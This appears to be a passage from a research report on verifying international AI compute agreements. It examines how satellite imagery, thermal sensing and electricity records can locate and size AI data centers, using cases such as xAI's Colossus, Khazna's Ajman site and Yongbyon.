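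| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 centimetres | They have few features of their own |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans on top | 50 centimetres | Air-cooled condensers also have large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 centimetres or less | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

Chillers remove heat from the fluid that cools the data hall, and cooling towers release heat into the air. A site may need only one of the two. The cooling tower fans at one Google site are 5.5 metres wide, or 11 pixels across in a 50-centimetre image. In a 10-metre Sentinel-2 image, each fan would be about half a pixel wide.

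Construction follows a fairly regular order. Workers clear the land, mark out the halls and lay foundations. Then they put up the steel frame, the roof and the outer walls, install the cooling and electrical equipment, and start up the computers. Before the roof hides the interior, an image from the foundation stage can sometimes show where the rows of computer racks will stand, which gives an early idea of the building's capacity.

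Satellites have much more time to photograph a data center under construction than they had to photograph an oil transfer at sea, which lasted only hours. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 16 months passed between the first land clearing and full operation of the first building, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI's growth. The same process took 20 months at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A satellite that took one clear picture a month would have photographed every major stage.

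Developers can skip most of those stages by reusing a building. In April 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site held 100,000 H100-equivalents by 2 September, just over four months later. An analyst looking for cleared land and new roofs would at first have seen little more than a new road.

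It is also hard to tell when the computers start running. Analysts look for construction equipment leaving and cars filling the car park. At the Huawei site, Epoch AI also used two other signs: water vapour above the towers and coloured streaks on the cooling fans. The streaks appear when the blades are moving, because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. But a building can look finished well before it is in use. Two more buildings at Abilene appeared complete on 24 March 2026, yet Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on 22 April that 200 megawatts were operating, about enough for only the first two buildings.

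### How does a data hall differ from a warehouse?

The Federation of American Scientists study suggests looking at a building's edges. If there are only trucks and loading bays there, it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A factory may have a substation and a hospital may have generators, but few buildings have all three on the scale of a large AI data center.

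The main building at Colossus covers about 0.07 square kilometres, by Epoch AI's measurement. Its computers can use about 340 megawatts, or nearly 5 kilowatts per square metre, and almost all of that power becomes heat. A warehouse of the same size produces a tiny fraction of that heat, so it doesn't need large arrays of cooling fans.

This difference is smaller for smaller data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, with large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual. There are millions of buildings in the smaller group, so the 3 percent with towers would still be a lot to rule out, although many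 of those towers are small rooftop units.

A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The 2025 draft agreement would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, so pictures of building exteriors could never be enough to check compliance with all of it.

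Some much larger data centers also lack the usual visible signs of cooling. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious outdoor fans. Epoch AI, which argued in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that massive chillers are hard to hide, acknowledges this and expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. For now, Amazon's cooling is difficult to count from above, even though the company was not trying to hide it.

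### When did images contradict a developer?

In October 2024 Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a new site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. It would have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and cover 100,000 square metres, or about a thousand Sentinel-2 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists study compared the company's statements with free images of the site:

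| Date | Khazna's statement | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 October 2024 | Work had begun | The site's outline and a strip of disturbed ground |
| 3 April 2025 | | Unfinished foundations, with bare soil to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | The "steel structures" were complete | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete, going over a dark foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Steel framing nearly complete, except at the eastern end |

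The October image supported the company's announcement. The image from early April is good evidence against the claim about the steel, but it was 18 days old when Khazna made the claim. The May and June images are more convincing because they show foundation work still going on more than a month after the steel was supposedly finished.

Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges. China's replies to the Panel about ships "entering ports" raised a similar problem, because an image can only contradict a statement that is specific enough. Khazna's opening date was easier to check. The company first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, which looked unrealistic from the images, and in April 2025 it moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

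Satellite images have also contradicted Musk's announcement that Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, had reached 1 gigawatt of capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. This is strong evidence against the claim if the analysts had found all the cooling equipment, because chips without enough cooling would overheat. Epoch AI estimates that the site has since passed a gigawatt.

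### What could analysts count at Colossus?

At the first Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists study used both the electrical and the cooling equipment. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published a satellite image annotated to show an 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A third substation later appeared that was about the same size as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested that it could supply a similar amount of power.

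The utility's figures supported this guess. In May 2025 it said xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, including 142 from the new substation, and had requested another 150. But the analyst could estimate megawatts from a patch of concrete only because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation next door. A state hiding a data center would not publish that figure. xAI also had gas turbines on the site, so the substations did not account for all of its power.

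Counting the cooling units gave a total of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. That range is too wide to confirm a declaration of exactly 300 megawatts, but it would show that a declaration of 10 megawatts was false, because even the low end is 20 times that figure.

The equipment also changed after the data center opened. By September 2025 xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers and was adding cooling towers, and Epoch AI temporarily lowered its estimate of the computers' power from 340 to 268 megawatts. By February 2026 all the air-cooled chillers were disconnected or gone. In May 2026 Anthropic, which was about to rent the whole site, gave the site's capacity as more than 300 megawatts.

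### How does a count of fans become a number of chips?

The Colossus range came from a method that Epoch AI developed because an AI data center's power use is often secret. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling helps to estimate power, which the group can then relate to computing capacity and cost. It works as follows:

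1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment. A mistake here can ruin the whole estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.
2. They count the units and their fans, and measure the width of the fans or the area of each unit. Blurry images and indoor equipment can both make the count wrong.
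3. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, turns those measurements into the cooling capacity of one unit. The true capacity can be as much as twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.
4. They multiply by the number of units to get the total cooling capacity, then divide by an overhead for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power, meaning the power available to the computers themselves. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.
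5. They multiply IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility. These defaults come from industry figures, and the real ratio varies with the cooling system.
6. They divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. For this they must know or guess the type of chip. Epoch usually infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.
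7. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each one and convert the total to H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chip in the previous step carries over into this one.

A factor of 1.4 means that if the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value is probably between 71 and 140. In the two cases where Epoch later obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, they were between 77 and 118 percent of a figure from another source. These results are encouraging, but they slightly overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

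One of the accurate cases was a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image showed seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons per minute for each "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts, so that flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts. This is less than 1 percent above the estimate from the image.

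Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building on the site at 79 megawatts, far below 210.5 megawatts, and its published timeline doesn't explain the gap. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips. Either way, a correct count of the cooling equipment can be a poor guide to how much computing goes on inside, and is more useful as an upper limit.

The conversion to computing capacity depends even more on information from elsewhere. Epoch assigns the same power to every building at Omaha, but assumes that newer buildings hold newer chips:

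| Building | In operation from | IT power, in megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 |

The last building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first while using the same power. An analyst who knew a building's power exactly but assumed the wrong chip generation could therefore badly misjudge its computing capacity. More efficient chips would also make a fixed limit on computing harder to enforce over time, because the same number of H100-equivalents would fit in a smaller building with less cooling.

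Colossus 2 offers a better check on the link between cooling and chips. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. A later stock-market filing by SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, described the first group of computers as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch thinks that figure covers only the AI servers and puts the IT power at 239 megawatts, so the estimate from the chillers was 5 to 16 percent too low. That is a good result, but the number and type of chips came from the company.

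### What do images leave out?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, their reasons were that the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all hard to work out from an image.

Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power capacity, at least for large sites with visible cooling. Actual consumption is harder to estimate, because an image can show a fan but not its speed. Epoch AI says that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. Heim and Pilz are still right that images don't reveal the type of chip. The number of chips is only slightly easier to determine, since analysts can calculate it from the power only if another source tells them the type.

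Images are worst at showing what the chips are being used for. Anthropic was due to start using Colossus around the beginning of June 2026, but Epoch AI saw no major change in an image of the site from 15 June, apart from some solar panels. A complete change of user left no visible trace, and a switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model probably wouldn't either.

According to the Federation of American Scientists piece, satellite images can't show chips, but they can be used to independently check construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. That would be useful under an agreement, because inspectors need to know which buildings to visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise suggests combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites.

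At the Huawei site, for example, Epoch AI found that the west and south zones had enough cooling for AI, but the third zone, in the north, did not. Inspectors with time for only a few buildings could start with the west and south zones. They would still have to go inside to learn much about the chips. Epoch inferred the chip types from other evidence, and its chip counts take into account a report that racks in the wider area were about 76 percent full.

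In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking the chips themselves, because few companies can make advanced AI chips and inspectors could follow them from the factory. They also note that developers are learning to train one model across many separate data centers. Better images would not help if each of those data centers looked too small to matter.

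### Did anyone find these sites from images alone?

The Ajman and Colossus studies began with sites that developers had already announced. At Ajman, an image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units. At the time, the yards could have been for almost anything, and they are recognizable as the start of a data center only in hindsight.

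Epoch AI mostly learns about sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It has found some sites in satellite images, but only after other information had narrowed the search. When it read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it looked through images of the county, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While studying a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

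By December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The estimate was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media, and 44 percent in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites.

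These percentages are not detection rates, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and mostly on the United States. Much of the missing capacity is probably in data centers that nobody is hiding and Epoch hasn't studied yet. The sites it has found also don't show how well it would find data centers in a state that issued no press releases and published no permits. The Federation of American Scientists author considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without a lead, because even a very large hall can look too ordinary to pick out.

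## Do heat and electricity use give a data center away?

A data center can look like a warehouse, but it uses far more electricity. Computers store almost no energy, so nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, including the power for fans and pumps. A data center that draws 10 megawatts therefore has to release about 10 megawatts of heat. Investigators could look for the warm equipment from above, or for an unusually large customer on the grid. So far, both methods seem better for checking what a known site is doing than for finding an unknown one.

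### How much of the heat can a satellite see?

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts of heat per square metre, around five times the power of full sunlight. The thermal cameras on the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres wide on the ground, compared with 30 metres for Landsat's ordinary images. Averaged over the 10,000 square metres of one thermal pixel, the heat is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as the midday sun.

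Fans blow most of a data center's heat out as warm air, or cooling towers release it in water vapour, so the roof stays far cooler than it would if the building radiated all its heat. A roof that shed 5,000 watts per square metre by radiation alone would have to reach about 280°C, which would be easy to see.

Satellite thermal cameras measure a data center's heat output and electricity use poorly. To see the ground, they use infrared wavelengths that pass through air easily. Air also gives off very little radiation at those wavelengths, so a stream of warm air barely shows up. Fan speed matters too. To carry away 10 megawatts, fans could move about 1,000 kilograms of air per second, which would leave the building 10°C warmer than it entered. If they moved twice as much air, it would leave only 5°C warmer and the metal around the fans would be cooler, although the building would release just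 as much heat.

Evaporation hides even more heat from a thermal camera. Evaporating about 4 litres of water per second absorbs 10 megawatts of heat, and the vapour can leave the cooling tower at close to the outside air temperature. A thermal camera can detect the droplets in the white plume that sometimes forms above a tower, but they aren't very warm either.

A thermal image of a data center therefore mostly shows warm solid equipment, such as fan housings, pipes and transformers. Equipment that covers 500 square metres and is 15°C warmer than its surroundings would fill 5 percent of a Landsat thermal pixel and raise the pixel's average temperature by only about 0.75°C. On a sunny day, a dark roof next door could easily raise it more. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, the same equipment would cover about 40 pixels and stand out clearly, especially at night.

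### What has SatVu shown?

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. In January 2026 it released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where computers earn cryptocurrency by doing calculations. SatVu said the image showed heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and revealed which parts of the site were running (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

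SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) makes the broader claim to investors that heat can reveal when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is plausible and would be useful, because a building can look finished in an ordinary image long before anyone switches on the computers. But the article is marketing, and it doesn't compare the heat in the image with the mine's electricity use. Its claim that thermal monitoring works "regardless of weather" is wrong for satellites, because clouds block thermal radiation.

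SatVu didn't give a date for the Rockdale image. Its second satellite, HotSat-2, did not launch until 30 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the image presumably came from HotSat-1, launched in the summer of 2023. The image could have been more than two years old when SatVu released it.

A better test would compare repeated images of one site with its meter readings. The heat a data center releases closely follows its electricity use. Electricity use follows computing less closely, because idle chips still draw power. Equipment temperature is the least reliable of these measures, since it also depends on wind, humidity, sunlight and fan speed. An image could therefore show that a cooling system is running without showing whether the computers are at 50 or 90 percent of capacity.

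These images are also poorly suited to searching because each one covers a small area. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so an area of 100 by 100 kilometres would take 625 scenes. SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. That would help investigators follow a site's activity, but they would still have to choose where to look.

The Federation of American Scientists study lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a subject for future research. According to the study, images at 3.5-metre resolution should show useful detail, including heat from roofs, chillers and substations.

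### What did heat reveal at Yongbyon?

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon is a useful comparison because analysts have watched it for decades and have other evidence of when its buildings were in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, published by Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examined 29 Landsat thermal images taken between January 2022 and March 2024.

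The analysts worked in four steps:

1. They collected roughly one image a month. The two satellites together pass about every eight days, but cloud and haze spoil some images.
2. They converted the infrared readings into surface temperatures.
3. They rescaled the temperatures so that they could compare a winter image with a summer one.
4. They laid the results over a sharp Maxar image to see which buildings were warm, and compared them with what was already known about the site's operations.

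At the two reactors, strong heat appeared only when a reactor was known to be operating. In other operating periods, the heat was weak or undetectable. On this evidence, strong heat probably means a reactor is running, but weak or undetectable heat doesn't rule that out.

Under an AI agreement, thermal images could help check a state's claim that it had shut down a data center. Strong heat from the cooling equipment would be a good reason to doubt the claim, but an image showing no heat would be much weaker evidence that the claim was true.

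The uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon may resemble a data center more closely than the reactors do, because it is a large hall of electrical machines that run continuously. Heat was a less reliable sign of activity there than at the reactors. It sometimes matched known activity at the plant and at the nearby Radiochemistry Laboratory, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, but it was weak or ambiguous in some months when activity was reported. The laboratory's location in a valley and the way roofs absorb heat could also mask or exaggerate the signal.

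Beyond Parallel warns against judging a building's status from thermal images alone, because even a strong signal can't show what is happening inside. The project notes, for example, that heat does not distinguish a reactor undergoing maintenance from one making plutonium for weapons.

The analysts also had the big advantage of already knowing where the two reactors were. Getting no false alarms there doesn't suggest that a search of a whole country would have none, because it would pick up every warm factory, heating plant and sunlit dark roof.

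Sharper thermal images help, but analysts still combine them with other evidence. A Stanford University team tested HotSat-1 thermal images alongside ordinary satellite images and open sources, and confirmed that a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational", according to Stanford HAI's event notice *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). The notice gives no indication of how much the thermal images contributed to the finding.

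### The turbines at Colossus

The best-documented use of heat images at an AI site concerns its power supply. After xAI announced its Colossus data center in Memphis in June 2024, it began installing gas turbines there to generate electricity. Residents noticed them and told the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit legal group that later represented xAI's opponents. In August, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits covering the site. The department found none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

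In January 2025 xAI applied for an air pollution permit for 15 turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center had the site photographed from a small aircraft, and the pictures showed 35. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, then said that only 15 of them were running.

Ordinary photographs were little use for checking his claim, because a turbine looks much the same on or off. The SELC therefore arranged another flight with a thermal camera and published the results on 24 April. The images showed more than 30 turbines operating. They came from only one flight, and a turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but it seems very unlikely that half of them were idle.

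The images were persuasive evidence of how many turbines were in use, but the legal dispute was about whether the turbines needed permits. According to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation that joined the case, the health department argued that the temporary turbines were exempt as "nonroad engines", a category that usually covers things like construction equipment. The Tri-State Defender reported that more than 30 turbines had run under a provision for equipment that stays less than a year.

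None of xAI's 35 turbines had a permit until 2 July 2025, as Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The Federation of American Scientists study wrongly states that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the other 20 were a clear violation. The dispute was about all 35 turbines, not just those 20.

In June 2025 the SELC gave notice on the NAACP's behalf that it intended to sue. The SELC says xAI afterwards removed the unpermitted turbines. The July permit allowed 15 permanent turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, described them as emergency backup power, but the NAACP pointed out that the permit let them run around the clock. In December the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss an appeal against the permit because it considered the dispute moot.

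A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines at the site. This agrees with the Shelby County Health Department's *PUBLIC NOTICE* of a later request to reduce the permitted number from 15 to 12. The notice names the applicant as CTC Property LLC, not xAI, so someone searching the records for xAI could easily have missed it. Investigators tracing tankers through offshore companies had the same problem.

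### The same dispute in Mississippi

By then xAI was doing much the same on a larger scale. In July 2025 its affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2 in Memphis. The public first learned that turbines were operating there in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

The NAACP (2026) alleges in a federal court complaint that xAI and MZX Tech installed 27 turbines without an air permit between August and December 2025. The turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months.

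In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, a reporter flew a thermal drone near the plant and recorded xAI running turbines without permits, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. The heat and the date of the footage together showed that xAI had kept the turbines on after the agency's statement.

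Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported that Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March and that there were 57 by June. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) noted that the environmental agency's new rule appeared to contradict the government's position. The court refused the department's request on 19 October. On 30 October it also refused xAI's, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", so the case is going ahead.

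In both places, thermal images provided a narrow piece of information that ordinary images could not. But residents had already seen or heard the turbines, and lawyers and reporters could fly over them and ask for official records. They also knew who the electricity was for. The Southaven plant is in a different state from the data center it supplies, so an analyst who found only the turbines would still have had to trace the electricity to learn what it powered.

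### Who has the electricity records?

A utility's meter can measure a data center's electricity use far better than any satellite. A data center that draws ten megawatts continuously uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant day and night.

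Many other customers fit that description. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. That range probably leaves out many in China, and a long list of other facilities has similar demand:

| Facility | Why its demand looks similar | What might distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | It uses huge amounts of power continuously | Very long halls and deliveries of raw material |
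| Chip factory | It runs day and night and needs a lot of cooling | Gas and chemical tanks, and large water supplies |
| Paper mill or chemical plant | Its machinery rarely stops | Tanks, chimneys and heavy freight traffic |
| Cold store | It needs constant refrigeration | Loading bays, and higher demand in hot weather |
| Large hospital or university | It needs power all night | Higher demand by day, and many visitors |
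| Cryptocurrency mine | It is also full of computers | Few backup generators, and shutdowns when power is expensive |

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out from a distance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest reach 500 megawatts. Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI models, so an inspector could quickly tell a mine from an AI data center, but neither the heat nor a monthly electricity bill would show which chips were inside.

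More detailed electricity records might reveal a data center. During AI training, thousands of chips can pause together to exchange results, so power demand may fall and rise again within seconds. A smelter or cold store wouldn't normally show that pattern. However, a meter that records one figure every 15 minutes would average out the swings, and operators have good reason to smooth them with batteries to protect the grid.

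The utility has the meter readings, the grid operator knows about large new connections, and regulators keep the permits. The Memphis utility published such figures for xAI, but a state that was hiding a data center wouldn't. It could order a private utility to keep quiet, or might own the utility. Investigators would be in much the same position as the UN Panel was with China's port records.

National electricity statistics wouldn't help much either. China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts. A 100-megawatt data center would account for less than one ten-thousandth of that.

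Outsiders can still look for the equipment that delivers the power. A site using hundreds of megawatts normally needs a high-voltage line and a large substation. To make room for the line, builders often clear a strip of land wide enough to see in free 10-metre images. Analysts could follow new lines from power stations and examine any that end at a building with no obvious need for so much electricity. This method is less useful for a 10-megawatt site, which may be able to use an existing local line. Even at a large site, analysts can use the substation to estimate only how much power it could deliver, which may be more than the site actually uses.

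Generating power on site keeps a data center's electricity use out of the utility's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a fairly easy way to evade power monitoring. But it makes the heat easier to find. Small gas turbines turn only about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, so a turbine supplying 10 megawatts also gives off roughly 20 megawatts of heat, mostly in exhaust at several hundred degrees. The turbines also make noise and need a pipeline or fuel deliveries.

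They also pollute the air, which satellites can measure. The SELC timeline mentions a study based on NASA data that found nitrogen dioxide rose 3 percent after xAI arrived in Memphis. A rise that small could support a case against a known plant, but it would be a very weak clue to the location of an unknown one, because traffic, weather and other industry could easily cause it too.

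## Could a state keep a large data center hidden?

A state could probably hide a large data center if it disguised the building well or split it into small sites. Outsiders have a fair chance of spotting an undisguised data center that uses more than about 10 megawatts, but there is little evidence for that figure, and several proposed agreements would also cover much smaller sites.

The difficulty depends on how much an investigator knows at the start. Measuring a known site is easiest. At Colossus, for example, analysts could count cooling units and turbines. Checking a suspected site is harder because the building may turn out to be something else, but the investigator still has only one place to photograph. Searching a whole country means applying the same checks to every large building in it, and at that scale even a very good test produces mostly false alarms.

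### Why is a search so much harder than a check?

Suppose a country has a million large buildings, and 10 of them are undeclared data centers. An image test that recognises all 10 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one in a thousand flagged buildings would be an undeclared data center.

Now suppose an informant says that one of 100 buildings in an industrial park is an undeclared data center. The same test would flag that building and, on average, one other. The tip has ruled out nearly all the buildings that the test could wrongly flag, though the test itself is no more accurate than before.

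To limit the national search to one false alarm per real site, the test could wrongly flag no more than 10 buildings in a million, or 0.001 percent. A second test that also had a 1 percent false-alarm rate would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, which seems too optimistic. A cryptocurrency mine can have both the cooling equipment and the steady power demand of a data center, so both tests could easily flag it by mistake.

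Inspectors couldn't visit every building on a list of 10,000. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, visiting all 10,000 buildings would take more than 550 years.

The images would be cheap by comparison. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. At the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, and could first use free images to rule out land without buildings.

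### What did Clymer's classifier find?

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program called *Data Center Classifier* in 2025. Its results are the main evidence on how large a data center must be for satellites to detect it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in Clymer's sample but missed all four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

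Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites Clymer tested, and how much a perfect score shows depends heavily on that number. If there were ten sites, a classifier that misses 26 percent of large sites would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding them all, so a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about a quarter. With 30 sites, that upper limit would be about 10 percent, and with 100 sites about 3 percent.

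The result for small sites is weaker still. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, so four misses don't prove that small sites are invisible. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit of detection could be 4 or 9 megawatts rather than the round figure of 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

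The bigger gap is that no false-alarm rate is reported for Clymer's classifier. A program that flagged every building would also find every data center above 10 megawatts. Without knowing how often the classifier flagged warehouses and factories, nobody can work out whether a national search with it would produce a list of 50 buildings or 50,000.

The Federation of American Scientists study is more pessimistic and calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". It says a working system would need many training images and an accurate, purpose-built model, and that telling data centers from other industrial sites would still be difficult. A classifier trained mostly on American sites might do worse in China, where substations are often indoors.

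### How much computing fits below 10 megawatts?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively concealing its data centers, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They add that concealment is poorly studied and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than published research suggests.

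Their figure of 10,000 comes from dividing the 10-megawatt limit by about one kilowatt per H100, but computing power per megawatt varies widely between sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratio Epoch projects for Google's newest Omaha building in 2028, it would hold about 51,000.

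A state with only less efficient chips would therefore be easier to catch, at least until its chips improved. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, computing that takes 10 megawatts now would take about 2.4.

The proposed agreements set very different limits. The strictest is the 2025 draft that starts at 16 H100s, which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster above that size, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten also list the limits in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both set one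 level above which a cluster needs a licence and a higher one above which it is illegal. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations per second, which allows a comparison:

| Proposal | Above the limit | Limit, in H100s | Power, in megawatts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MIRI's 2025 draft | Registration and monitoring | 16 | 0.016 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 100 | 0.1 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licence | 1,000 | 1 |
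| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10,000 | 10 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 100,000 | 100 |

Only the two bans apply at sizes that satellites have a reasonable chance of detecting. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers and use about as much electricity as 13 American homes.

Some proposals cover such small clusters because even a small cluster can do a lot of training given enough time. The proposed agreements also limit the total number of calculations in one training run. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would take to reach each limit if its H100s ran at 40 percent of their top speed. The middle limit comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

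| Most calculations allowed in one training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's 2025 draft) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ (*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*) | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

How useful satellites would be depends heavily on the limit that negotiators choose. A state would need something like 100,000 chips for most of a year to break a limit of 10²⁷ operations, and investigators would have a fair chance of noticing a site that large. But a one-megawatt site could break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month, and Clymer's classifier missed the only sites of about that size in its sample.

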